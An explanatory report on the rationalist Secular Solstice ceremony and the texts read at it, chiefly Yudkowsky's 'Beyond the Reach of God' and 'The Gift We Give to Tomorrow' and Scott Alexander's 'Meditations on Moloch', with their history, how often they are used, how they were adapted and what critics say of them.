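# Rationalist texts read at the Secular Solstice: Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and others

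## What is the Secular Solstice, and which rationalist texts are read at it?

The Secular Solstice is a non-religious winter ceremony of songs and speeches. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who grew up Catholic, held the first one in New York in December 2011, and groups in several countries now hold their own each year. Most attendees belong to the rationalist community, which formed around the forum LessWrong and a few related blogs. Its members try to reason better, and many of them worry that artificial intelligence could end the human race.

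The community's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, evolution, ethics and AI that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Two of them became Solstice readings. "Beyond the Reach of God" describes a universe in which nothing intervenes to prevent the worst outcomes, and "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" asks how natural selection, an unfeeling process, produced creatures that love. Organizers later added "500 Million, But Not a Single One More", a short tribute to the people who ended smallpox, and "The Goddess of Everything Else", a fable about evolution and cooperation by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's long essay "Meditations on Moloch", about competitions that leave every competitor worse off, covers related ideas but is rarely, if ever, read at the Solstice.

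### From a living room to a theatre

Arnold loved his family's Christmas Eve, when twenty-odd relatives sang for hours, moving from silly songs to "Silent Night". He did not believe the words, and he knew of no equally weighty songs about things he did believe. *What is Solstice?* (Speyer, 2024) describes the holiday to newcomers as an attempt to match the winter gatherings of religious people "without compromising on truth". Arnold explained in *Designing Ritual* (2012) that he drew the content of the first evening from the Sequences and deliberately borrowed its form from religious custom, chiefly his family's Christmas, but also some experience of the Catholic Mass and the Jewish Seder.

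About twenty friends came to Arnold's home that first year and sat among oil lamps, plasma balls and toy lightsabers. Much of the early singing was about the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories are set in a cosmos indifferent to human beings, but Arnold soon decided there had been too much Lovecraft. On the website Secular Solstice, the organizers report that 50 people attended in the second year and 150 in the third. Werbos, in *Solstice, Then And Now*, dates the first official event to that third year, 2013, and remembers Arnold trying out the songs on visitors to a New York meetup in early 2012. Before the 2013 event, Arnold appealed for money on Kickstarter in a post that LessWrong's *Secular Solstice* page lists as "The Big One".

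Secular Solstice gatherings now vary widely in size. Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* reports that nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley theatre in December 2025 for an evening with a live band and a choir of 28. *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025*, written by that event's host, describes a gathering of twelve people around a living-room table that winter, where the host ran the slides with a foot pedal.

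### Where a reading falls in the evening

Nearly every Solstice goes from light into darkness and back. The 2012 program, which Arnold ran for fifty people in a shared house in New York, is a good example because it included both of Yudkowsky's essays.

The Solstice opened with loud, funny songs about the end of the world. As the songs grew quieter, the hosts dimmed the lights and put out flames. The somber part began with "Beyond the Reach of God", followed by eight more pieces about people who have no protector and must manage anyway. Only one candle was still burning when "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" was read. Yudkowsky wrote it as a conversation, so two or more people can read it together, and its closing lines look back on the Earth as if from a distant future. When the reading ended, someone put out the candle and the listeners sat in the dark.

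That last stretch is the Moment of Darkness. In 2012 Arnold used it to talk about his grandmother, who lost first her mobility, then her memory, and finally most of her speech. Her funeral was a Catholic Mass. He had stopped believing the Lord's Prayer, but he was grateful to stand with a hundred people who could all say it without thinking. He told the room that grieving people have no energy for new words and need ones they already know and share. This is probably the best explanation of why a community of argumentative atheists would want fixed readings. It also explains the purpose of the darkness, in which participants spend a few minutes together facing facts about death and suffering that they usually avoid, before the hosts bring the light back. That year the return of the light began with time-lapse film of the stars from the International Space Station and "Brighter Than Today",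 Arnold's song about the discovery of fire.

The uplifting part of the Solstice is harder to get right than the dark part before it. After the first Solstice, some participants told Arnold that the dark part had nearly made them cry, but that too few uplifting songs followed it. He had also cut "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" so heavily that it lost much of its force. He blamed this mistake partly on having spent three weeks reading about the cruelty of the universe.

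Hosts vary the pattern. In Copenhagen in 2025, the central speech was a question-and-answer version of "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", with a guest reading the questions aloud. The host kept the middle candle lit all evening because the group seemed to need a gentler event. In Berkeley, the chandeliers dimmed slightly with each somber piece until Arnold, sitting on the edge of the stage, told the audience he did not think humanity was going to make it.

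### Who the readings were for

Arnold posted draft spoken versions of both Yudkowsky essays on LessWrong in 2011 and asked for comments. Several readers worried that outsiders would not understand them. One passage mentioned a dragon in a garage, a stock example in the Sequences of a belief that its holder protects from every test. Another commenter stumbled over the term "fun-theoretic". Arnold replied that the audience was a group of friends who had read the Sequences. He called the event "a bonding ritual for people who already share our memes" and said he did not mean it to spread those ideas to newcomers, though he might adapt the texts for others if it went well.

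Within weeks of the first gathering he was planning to approach humanist and skeptical groups, though he noted that serving several tribes at once might dilute the values of each. The Secular Solstice website is aimed more broadly still, at people whose outlook rests on science, progress and compassion, and does not mention any prior reading. In *Introduction (Bay 2023)*, Tchetchetkine welcomed locals, travellers who treat the event as a pilgrimage, livestream viewers and people at their first Solstice. The announcement for *Boston Secular Solstice 2025* warns newcomers to expect speeches about death and "social pressure to join in the singing".

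Arnold told Royster that he had once pictured the Secular Solstice as a mainstream holiday for atheists and skeptics, but acknowledged that it had largely become a rationalist one. Speyer likewise begins a definition for newcomers by calling it a holiday "designed by and for rationalists".

The mood has also changed since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Werbos reports that many participants now think the world may end soon, and that the programs contain more pieces about making meaning in limited time. Arnold built the 2025 Berkeley evening around the possibility of extinction by AI. Amanda Luce, an attendee, had feared that this would shut out newcomers, but wrote afterwards that the service had been "for the AI Doomers" and that they sometimes need a ritual of their own. A small minority told the organizers they felt alienated or annoyed. Arnold said the theme had been important to do once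 but would be unhealthy every year.

All this changes how a reading affects its listeners. Someone who has worked through the Sequences hears "Beyond the Reach of God" as a reminder of conclusions they have already had the chance to dispute, while a first-time guest hears them without that chance, in the dark, among several hundred people who seem to accept them.

### How often the texts appear

In January 2025, the compiler of a starter program for new groups ran a script over Secular Solstice Resources, a volunteer website that archives programs, and published the twenty most frequent speeches. The table shows the top entries and the texts relevant to this report.

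| Speech | Uses in the archive |
|---|---|
| "Minute of Silence" | 17 |
| "Beyond the Reach of God" | 13 |
| "500 Million, But Not a Single One More" | 10 |
| "The Road to Wisdom" | 10 |
| "Pale Blue Dot" | 10 |
| "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" | 8 |
| "The Goddess of Everything Else" (abridged) | 3 |
| "Meditations on Moloch" | not among the twenty |

"Beyond the Reach of God" is the most common spoken piece, since the top entry is a silence. The most frequent song, "Brighter Than Today", has 38 uses. If no program lists it twice, the archive holds at least 38 programs, and Yudkowsky's essay appears in about a third of them at most. Songs recur across programs much more than speeches do.

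The script counted versions of a speech separately (a call-and-response piece called "Defiance" appears twice, with 8 uses in its abridged form and 3 in full), so "Goddess" may have been used more than the three times listed for its abridged version. "Meditations on Moloch" is not on the list, whose last entries have three uses each, so it was used at most three times and possibly never.

A larger problem is that the archive overrepresents New York, as its compiler acknowledged, and is missing many Bay Area programs. One reader pointed out that New York also has the steadiest repertoire, so one city repeating a piece can push it up the list, and suggested counting cities instead. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The figures give a decent idea of which texts organizers return to, but a poor one of how many people have heard them, because a gathering in a living room counts the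 same as one in a packed theatre.

There is little evidence from the winter of 2025, which came after the count. Copenhagen's solstice that winter included "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow". Royster's news story about the Berkeley solstice mentions none of the five texts, but it doesn't give the full program. It does mention an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war. It also reports that Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue."

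It is unusual to repeat a speech in the darkest part of the evening. For the first several ceremonies, Arnold wrote a new one each year, drawing on a recent grief, and others followed his example. In *The Meditation on Winter* (2022) he called this "pretty obnoxious" as a holiday design, because it requires an organizer who has suffered that year and can turn the suffering into a good speech with some philosophical content. Many darkness speeches are tied to the events of one year, but Arnold named two that make sense to repeat, "Beyond the Reach of God" and the smallpox tribute. Neither quite suited him as the standard speech for the Moment of Darkness, so he wrote a candidate, to be given preferably outdoors with everyone's coats off. The speaker describes a stranger who will freeze to death before morning, then leads seven slow breaths and blows out the last candle. Arnold estimates that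 about seven people die in the time one breath takes.

### Scripture, and Arnold's answer

Many LessWrong readers were delighted by the report of the first Solstice, but some worried that a group was reciting Yudkowsky by candlelight when he had spent years teaching people to question what they were told. One commenter found everything harmless except the readings, which seemed to be taking the place of a sacred text. After the second Solstice, another objected to using Yudkowsky's essays as a kind of Mass or sermon and thought this took the wrong lesson from them. Arnold did little to reassure the doubters when he cheerfully told Yudkowsky that the ritual book was full of phrases like "And now, a reading from the Sequences of Eliezer".

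The strongest version of the objection was that the group might sing about an idea for ten years, to a catchy tune, and then learn that the idea is false. Some members would want to keep the song for the sake of tradition. Arnold replied with a rule at the front of the book that every year the organizers must re-examine every ritual and change at least one that nobody has changed before. Another reader doubted that this could work, since much of a ritual's value lies in its staying the same. The two aims do conflict, because people can't rely on knowing a text by heart when someone dies if it is open to rewriting every December.

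Arnold's positive case for ritual was emotional. He wrote in 2011 that studying rationality had made him better at finding good solutions but had not made those solutions move him. A million starving strangers moved him less than one smiling orphan to whom he could hand a Christmas present. He thought ritual might close that gap. On this view, people should come to a Solstice to absorb something they already accept but have trouble taking in, rather than to find out what is true. This applies especially to ideas that involve very large numbers or very great horrors.

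He conceded that the method is dangerous, because it strengthens false ideas just as well as true ones and can make a true one take up far more of people's lives than it should. He also thought the critics had misplaced their concern, since a forum that discusses the same few ideas every day probably shapes belief more than one night of singing does. From 2012 he put a disclaimer at the front of the ritual books, and in 2018 he published a version of it for anyone thinking of attending. He advised them to consider first, "in the light of day", whether the ideas seem true and good, and whether they want to use emotion to fix them in place. He added that people who are unsure may still come if they trust that the experience is worth having.

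This is a reasonable answer for the twenty friends of 2011, but a weaker one for a newcomer who bought a ticket on a friend's advice and has not spent the daylight hours with the Sequences. Jeffrey Heninger, an unusual guest as a practising Christian who worked at an AI safety office, attended the Berkeley event in December 2023. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (2024), he complained that the speakers raised the audience's fear of AI by treating the danger as common knowledge, without arguing for it, and that people on that stage have unusual power over what the community regards as normal to believe. A long-time participant who had organized Solstices in Boston replied and granted the main point, that the ceremony presupposes a worldview and does not argue for it. The organizer considered "Beyond the Reach of God", whose message is that humanity has no guarantee of survival, the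 emotional core of the darkness, and thought that softening this message to make believers comfortable would defeat one of the Solstice's purposes.

Organizers do seem to make a habit of revising smaller details. Werbos describes yearly arguments over the wording of songs and speeches, and organizers have removed a false line about the Church torturing Galileo. The post with the most votes on LessWrong's Solstice page is Heninger's correction of an astronomical error in a song.

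## What do Yudkowsky's two essays say about a universe that does not care?

Yudkowsky posted both essays in 2008, "The Gift" in July and "Beyond the Reach of God" in October. The Boston organizer called the October essay the emotional core of the darkness. Yudkowsky wrote it to break his habit of assuming that everything would be all right in the end. The habit had persisted long after he stopped believing in God, and he had come to see it as the root of his worst mistakes.

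### A God with a threshold

*Beyond the Reach of God* starts with the God Yudkowsky believed in as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. Nobody expected that God to fetch a lemonade from the refrigerator, and his not granting every request was no reason to doubt him, since good parents also leave their children to do things for themselves. But even parents who want a self-reliant child don't let a toddler get run over, and a loving God would step in at some threshold of horror, though people could argue about where it lay. Yudkowsky's clearest case of what would cross it was the complete annihilation of a mind. He regards a God who never acts, however bad things get, as an invention that protects a belief from evidence.

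Suppose a programmer tries to escape this God by simulating a universe whose conscious inhabitants suffer forever. God would notice and alter the transistors. But the programmer can also ask, without running the simulation, what follows from a given starting position and set of rules. The answer is mathematical, and God could no more change it than make seven an even number.

Yudkowsky's example of such a universe is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three live neighbours will be alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell will be dead.

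A horizontal row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid becomes a column at the next step, then a row again, and so on forever. The middle cell has two live neighbours and stays alive, while each end cell has only one and dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. Every other empty cell has at most two live neighbours and stays dead. If the row starts with only two live cells, each has one live neighbour, so both die and the grid stays empty for good, even if someone wanted to keep the pattern.

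Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so Yudkowsky supposes that a large enough pattern could contain thinking beings. They would catch diseases because viruses had evolved too, and they would learn nothing from being ill. One of them might, like Genghis Khan, murder a million people and die rich and happy. If his victims called for help, whether they got it would depend on which cells happened to be on.

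Yudkowsky then asks whether this world sounds familiar. Physics is also a set of rules, and none of them limits how bad an outcome can get.

Yudkowsky directs this argument at other atheists. He thinks many of them stopped believing in God but still assume there is a limit to how bad things can get. They trust democracy, technology, or cooperation that benefits everyone, and assume that these could never lead to anything really terrible. He once felt the same way about human extinction. When people feel that a disaster would not be allowed, he wants them to ask who would forbid it. If nobody would, the feeling is no evidence about what will happen.

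His historical example is the conception of Adolf Hitler. If it had happened an hour earlier or later, a different sperm might have produced a different child and changed the twentieth century, much as one missing cell empties the grid. People resist the idea that millions of deaths depended on something so small, and Yudkowsky suspects that they want history to make more sense than it does. He says the same of cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It seems ridiculous that a programmer with a life-insurance policy might live into the far future while Einstein rots in a grave, but nothing in physics prevents ridiculous outcomes.

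### Possible is not the same as likely

The argument shows that catastrophe is possible but gives no reason to think it likely, because rules that don't prevent bad outcomes don't prevent good ones either. Yudkowsky writes that people who cannot picture a lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens "aren't yet ready to argue probabilities", so he is preparing readers for an argument about risk that they still need to have. An early commenter said that readers would want positive arguments before assigning large probabilities to the scenarios Yudkowsky wanted them to worry about. He replied that this was fair, but that no amount of argument would convince someone who was sure things would be fine.

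Another commenter applied the essay to Yudkowsky's advice to sign up for cryonics. In an unprotected universe, the first civilization able to revive the dead might be a theocracy that revives them to torture them. The reply was that cryonics is still a gamble worth taking. That is reasonable, but anyone who says it has to let other people make a similar argument about extinction, and both arguments then depend on estimates of probability.

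The claim that an outcome's badness is no evidence that it won't happen also holds less well for disasters people can foresee than for asteroids, because people try to prevent the disasters they foresee, and their efforts are part of the physical world too. A democracy may be unlikely to do certain terrible things partly because voters would find them terrible. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he ends by hoping that humanity will build some guardrails. But it means that trust in an institution can be based on its record rather than left over from religion.

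Yudkowsky is too quick to suspect wishful thinking in the Hitler example. He writes that the main reason to doubt Hitler's decisive role would be a refusal to accept that the universe could make so little sense. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond the Reach of God* pointed out that John Maynard Keynes had warned in 1919, when Hitler was a nobody, that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing another war. On this view, Europe was already close to war and Hitler was one of many people who could have set it off. A reply made the narrower and defensible claim that without Hitler the century would have gone very differently, and the war might not have happened. Still, Keynes's reasons concerned economics and revenge, and a person can find them convincing without believing that history is fair.

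Religious readers could object at an earlier step that if consciousness requires an immaterial soul, perhaps no pattern in Life can suffer, and God has nothing to prevent. Others answered that an omnipotent God could give souls to simulated beings too. The thought experiment is therefore weak as an argument against theism, but one commenter noted that Yudkowsky wasn't offering it as one, and summarized the essay as "act as though God won't save you".

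### How a loveless process produced love

In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky starts from the same unfeeling universe and asks how it came to contain love. The essay is a dialogue in which one voice keeps being amazed and the other keeps replying that there is no mystery. Scott Alexander later took up the same question in a fable.

Natural selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, even when their spread harms the species as a whole, and this can drive the species extinct. The second voice says mothers love their children because children share their mother's genes, so genes for maternal love tend to spread. To explain why mothers also love adopted children, it says that mothers did not evolve the goal of spreading their genes, which nobody knew existed for most of human history. They evolved feelings that usually had that effect, and those feelings don't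 switch off when a child is adopted.

The second voice explains friendship between unrelated people with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who betray each other get 1 each, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. In a single round, betrayal always scores higher. But over ten rounds against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points and one who always betrays gets 14. Hunter-gatherers often dealt with the same people repeatedly, so a tendency to return favours could spread.

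This explains why people keep useful friends, but not why some people die for their friends. The second voice says that humans can tell true friends from fair-weather ones, at least roughly, and save their devotion for the true ones. A person with many true friends is formidable, so sincere loyalty can benefit people on average even though it sometimes gets them killed.

Gandhi is harder to explain, because he tried to serve people whether or not they served him. The second voice says that humans appeal to fairness, duty and empathy when they argue about what the group should do, and that they like simple principles. Such arguments might lead them to the principle that nobody should hurt anybody. The first voice remarks that this "could explain any possible human behavior", and the second replies that Gandhi must have had some natural cause unless he was magic.

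The first voice has the stronger argument. Gandhi had natural causes, but that doesn't show they were the ones listed, and a similar list could account for Genghis Khan. The kinship explanation is much stronger because it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. If care evolved by helping shared genes, animals should generally do more for close relatives than for distant ones, and biologists can check whether they do. Yudkowsky's account of flowers is weaker. He writes that they attract bees by imitating bees' mating signs, which is true of some orchids, but most bee-pollinated flowers attract bees with nectar and pollen. When commenters on the original post began inventing evolutionary explanations of music, including one in which women chose mates by the quality of their hunting songs, others complained that such stories give evolutionary psychology its bad reputation.

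Yudkowsky's main point, which does not depend on these details, is that an explanation of love has to begin with something that is not love, because otherwise it leaves love unexplained. If a hidden designer wanted loving creatures, we would still have to explain where the designer got that wish.

The first voice then says it is amazing that evolution produced creatures who are capable of mercy and praise love rather than hate, when it produced no remedy for elephants that starve after running out of teeth and no anaesthetic for dying gazelles. The second voice answers that people are marvelling "at the fact that your values coincide with themselves". Minds that had evolved to prize something else could admire their own values just as much. An observer with no values would not find love impressive, and every argument for love's importance appeals to something else that humans happen to value.

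The speakers in the dialogue finally agree to call the arrival of love a "moral miracle". It broke no physical law and would not surprise someone who knew all the causes, but it was wonderful by the standards that evolved along with it. The dialogue closes with a story for distant descendants. Children ask why they can love, and their parents answer that they love too and created their children to love. The children keep asking until someone has to tell them about the first lovers, who lived on a planet called Earth and were made by something that did not love.

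One of the first commenters asked whether being so impressed with love might be a bias, since people can cooperate and raise children without it, and it also causes heartbreak and divorce. Another answered that love can lead to biased beliefs, but that valuing it is not a belief and so cannot be mistaken. This answers the charge of error well, but it does not explain why people should pass on love and not, say, hatred of outsiders, which also evolved. A third commenter asked whether the same dialogue, with religious feeling in place of love, would argue for passing on religion. The evolutionary part would work about as well, though religions also make factual claims that can be false. Yudkowsky thinks people can only choose among their inherited feelings by consulting other values they already have, and that there is no firmer foundation.

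### What the audience hears

Arnold cut "Beyond the Reach of God" from 3,315 words to about 1,090. He dropped Hitler and most of the cryonics argument, keeping only the advice to sign up, and replaced the mention of Einstein's grave with two lines of his own: "Just dead. Just because." He also added capitalism to the list of things that rationalists trust too much. One reader missed a favourite paragraph, in which the Khan tortures people to death and no one comes, so Arnold put back a shorter version. In it, the victims will be saved only if the right cells are 0 or 1. Because Arnold had removed the name "Game of Life", a listener who doesn't know the original can't tell what these cells are.

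A more serious loss is the sentence about not yet being ready to argue probabilities. Without it, the audience goes from the examples of misplaced trust to advice about seat belts, health insurance and cryonics, and is never told that the argument was about what is possible, not what is likely. Listeners have to work out this limit themselves, while readers of the full essay can see it.

A commenter preferred "I'm speaking now" to Yudkowsky's "this essay was written". Arnold liked the force of the new wording and used it, although he felt presumptuous pretending to be Yudkowsky.

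Arnold's version of the dialogue, *The Gift We Give Tomorrow*, was about 1,245 words, or seven minutes, long. He broke it into short lines to guide the timing and added a comparison of evolution to Azathoth, a mindless god in Lovecraft's stories. He first removed the hidden designer, then restored it as a "godlike figure". He also tried ending on the words "beyond the reach of God", but one reader thought this destroyed some of the finale's beauty. He had assembled what he called some of the most depressing sentences he had ever read in the other piece, and he then went back to Yudkowsky's gentler ending for this one.

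The spoken dialogue leaves out the flowers, which the argument hardly needs, and nearly all the discussion of why human values look marvellous to humans. One sentence of that discussion remains, about a miracle "from the perspective of the morality that was produced", and a reader of the draft said the lines around it were confusing. Listeners hear nearly all of the wonder but very little of the case against taking it at face value.

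AI is less prominent in the spoken texts, but it is still there. Arnold cut the October essay's comparison of God to a benevolent superintelligence that might not hand over a banana on request. He kept the mention of human extinction, the suggestion of a cheque to an organization working on existential risk, and the hope that a superintelligence would find the raw universe less dangerous than people do. He also kept the line that "building an adult is itself an adult challenge", which a listener could easily take to be about growing up. In Yudkowsky's original, the adult is such a superintelligence, and humanity could die if it gets the creation wrong. According to the preface to Secular Solstice's *Beyond the Reach of God (Spoken Word Version)*, an adaptation for a wider public, Yudkowsky wrote the essay in the context of AI, and the cuts favour its more universal parts.

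"The Gift" at most hints at AI. One reader of Arnold's draft noticed that the parents in the closing story speak of "creating" their children and of ancestors whom nobody designed, which suggests that the storytellers were designed. Arnold said he had not read the story that way, and he did not change the lines.

### No plot armor

Heninger, the Christian guest at Berkeley in 2023, objected to the evening's pride in humanity as well as its treatment of AI. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* he compared the evening to a story from his own tradition, in which hardship makes people humble and they turn to God. He wrote that the Solstice also begins with human troubles but then turns to pride, with humanity solving all its problems by its own efforts.

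The Boston organizer answered that the message of "Beyond the Reach of God" is "Humanity does not have plot armor." A film's hero has plot armor when he survives because the story can't go on without him. The organizer argued that Christianity teaches that people do have plot armor, by promising the cancer patient an afterlife and implying that no AI researcher can kill everyone by mistake, since God could intervene.

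This summarizes the essay very well but Christianity poorly. Many churches teach that souls can be lost, and Christians have always had to make sense of disasters that God did not stop. Heninger's charge of pride also fits the triumphant songs at the end of the evening better than Yudkowsky's text. Yudkowsky writes that even a twelfth-century peasant who understood the situation could do nothing to escape annihilation, and that people who think a rationalist must always find a way out have simply made rationality the thing they trust. In his reply, Heninger asked organizers to remove needless insults to religion and to acknowledge, once or twice, that some of the moral giants they build on were Christian, which is much less than asking for a new story.

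### Deep atheism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith named this outlook in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). Shallow atheism, in his terms, rejects an all-powerful and perfectly good God. Deep atheism extends the same mistrust to nature, parents, teachers, institutions and even intelligence, since a very clever mind need not want anything good. Yudkowsky's fear of AI comes from this mistrust of intelligence.

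Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky conflates a willingness to follow the evidence, even when it might lead somewhere horrible, with factual judgments about how far particular people and institutions deserve trust. Someone can be fully willing to follow the evidence and still conclude, on good evidence, that their parents are sensible and their civilization is competent. Yudkowsky often treats such people as if they lacked that willingness, as he did with atheists who argue that the Second World War was inevitable. Vigilance also takes time and effort, and the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it without some estimate of the odds. Carlsmith does find Yudkowsky powerful on the evidence itself, above all when he writes about death.

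Carlsmith explains how goodness can arise in an indifferent universe much as "The Gift" does. Nature made creatures with hearts and shaped those hearts around things in their surroundings, such as friendship and love, so it is no coincidence that much of what people value lies within reach. He adds that whether an indifferent universe seems bleak depends on what a person counts as good. Most heaps of sand will disappoint someone who wants a sandcastle but satisfy someone who only wants the sand not to suffer.

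Carlsmith attended his first Solstice soon after Donald Trump's election in 2016, when a lot felt bleak to him. He remembered the speakers' message as "it might not be OK; we don't know", and was grateful that nobody offered comfort without evidence. But he disagrees with a saying popular among rationalists, that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. Knowing about a danger is different from living with it, and the knowledge has broken some people. Yudkowsky made some allowance for this by warning at the top of his essay that readers who put happiness first should consider not reading on. Arnold's spoken version omits that warning but keeps a later one, which comes after the audience has heard how the Khan's victims died screaming.

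## How do Scott Alexander's two texts explain competition and cooperation?

In his two essays, Yudkowsky traces the cruelty of the world to physics and natural selection, which have no goals. In "Meditations on Moloch", which he posted in July 2014, Scott Alexander asks instead why people, who do have goals, keep up arrangements that all of them hate, even though they can often see what would make everyone better off. Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where the ancient god of child sacrifice stands for the machinery of modern civilization. He doesn't think a demon is responsible, but he finds that picturing the system as a person helps people notice that no one is in charge of it.

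Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. As long as people expect the rules to be enforced, each person obeys for fear of being killed by the others, who obey for the same reason. They would all be glad to stop together, but anyone who stopped first would risk being killed.

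In Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the blogger Artir argues that the rules in Alexander's example would eventually collapse. Someone would complain over dinner to relatives who would never kill them, the relatives would admit they agreed, and the news would spread from family to family. This is probably too optimistic, because the person complaining would have to be sure of everyone at the table. But Artir is right that people have loyalties that Alexander's example leaves out.

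### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's central example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, about five years after writing it. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700.

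Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others see this and start to copy him.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 a month, however many others have already done so, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together lose $700 a month. Once more than 300 farmers have switched off their filters, even they earn less than the $700 they started with, but any of them who switched back on alone would lose another $299.

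Steve proposes a pact to use filters, and everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699. The pact soon falls apart. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter. A fine of $300 a month would be enough. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

Artir thought the farmers could manage without a king. They would sign a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign, and a court would fine anyone who later broke it. Mike gets $700 if he signs and nothing if he refuses, since his refusal cancels the contract. But the other 999 would then have good reason to sign a new contract without Mike and earn $699 each, and Mike knows this. Any contract with more than 300 members is better than none. The farmers also still need a court that can collect fines,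 which is most of what Alexander wanted from a king.

Artir also suggested that much of the pessimism would disappear if Alexander assumed that people were 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. In the lake example, though, a farmer who was 95 percent selfish would still turn off his filter. If he counted each dollar his neighbours lost as five cents of his own, he would put the harm at about $50, against a gain of $299. He would leave the filter on only if he counted each dollar as about thirty cents or more.

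Alexander's real-world example is the northern cod fishery off Canada, where no crew wanted to fish less and leave more for its competitors, and the stock collapsed. He blamed resistance to regulation. But Canada had set catch limits for years before it closed the fishery in 1992, and those limits were too high, so preventing overfishing may require a competent regulator as well as a powerful one.

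Alexander calls situations like this multipolar traps. Several parties compete for the same thing, such as profit, votes or offspring. One finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value, and the rest must do the same or lose their place. Once everyone has done it, nobody is further ahead than before, and what they sacrificed is gone. In another of his examples, rats on an island with plenty of food spend their spare time making art until the island fills up. A sect that gives up art to look for food then leaves slightly more descendants each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

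Only some of his fourteen examples, such as arms races and sweatshops, fit the definition well. He concedes that weaker competition, as among scientists or members of Congress, drives nobody to the edge of survival and only produces waste that no insider has a reason to stop. Artir complained that Alexander had lumped together problems with different causes. People who overbid in a trick auction don't understand the rules, gamblers in Las Vegas have a weakness for gambling, and companies that receive subsidies want them. Explaining the rules can fix the auction but would not help the fish farms.

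### Why the traps have not closed

Alexander thinks four things have kept competition from making the world much worse than it is. Spare resources let people make art and fall in love without losing out to rivals who don't. He compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it feast until their growing numbers have eaten it. Physical limits also restrain competition, since an owner can't profit from slaves he starves, and a sect that wants as many children as possible is still limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. Markets and elections make competitors serve human values, because a coffee plantation has to please customers and attract workers, and politicians need votes. Finally, people coordinate by making and enforcing agreements, through governments but also through guilds, religions and students who shun cheats.

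He expects technology to weaken all four. Minds running on computers could copy themselves in moments and use up any surplus. Robots don't need food or sleep, and a plantation that uses them no longer has to attract workers. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, most people will have no labour to sell and little money to spend, so businesses will have no reason to serve them. Better propaganda makes it easier for politicians to win votes without governing well. Coordination works only when the coordinators have most of the force, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have more force than everyone else combined.

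Physical limits, one of these restraints, may be weaker than Alexander supposed. He relied on the historian John Moes, who thought that the brutal slavery of the American South was economically inefficient. Artir replied that most economic historians now disagree. If cruelty was that profitable, physical limits allow much more of it than Alexander hoped, and preventing it depends more on the other three restraints.

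The last thing people might lose to competition is consciousness. A decade earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined people who had copied their minds into computers and begun to buy in skills they used to have. One person stops doing arithmetic because a specialized module does it better, then hands over language, then decisions about her own life. Those who insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out. The final society could be immensely rich and clever but have nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth.

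### The Gardener and his critics

Alexander concludes that only a power without rivals can end this for good. He sees some merit in monarchy, since a king who has already won everything no longer has to compete. But the king may turn out to be a Stalin, and even a well-run kingdom faces foreign armies, ideas and trade. So Alexander wants "a Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to prevent the competitions that would eliminate them. As its emblem he uses Elua, the god of flowers and free love in Jacqueline Carey's novels, and makes him the god of art, science and everything else people care about that competition would destroy.

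Heninger's charge of pride fits this essay, though it hardly fits Yudkowsky's. Alexander anticipated the charge and argued that the real arrogance is expecting an indifferent universe to spare us or bargain with us. He argued that replacing the universe's blind forces is the more modest plan because it at least gives people something to do.

Several readers denied that kings are free of incentives, since a dictator has to keep generals and officials happy and can lose power to any of them. Artir added that kings compete with other kings, so the argument could work only for a monarch of the whole world. These objections defeat the case for ordinary monarchy, which Alexander had already rejected, but a superintelligence would have no generals to keep happy. The objection about competition is stronger before a superintelligence exists, because its builders will be competing with others, and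 a builder who takes extra time to get its values right may lose to one who doesn't. Alexander says that several superintelligences arriving at once would be a disaster, but he relies on the speed of the process to produce a single winner and says little about why the winner should be the careful one.

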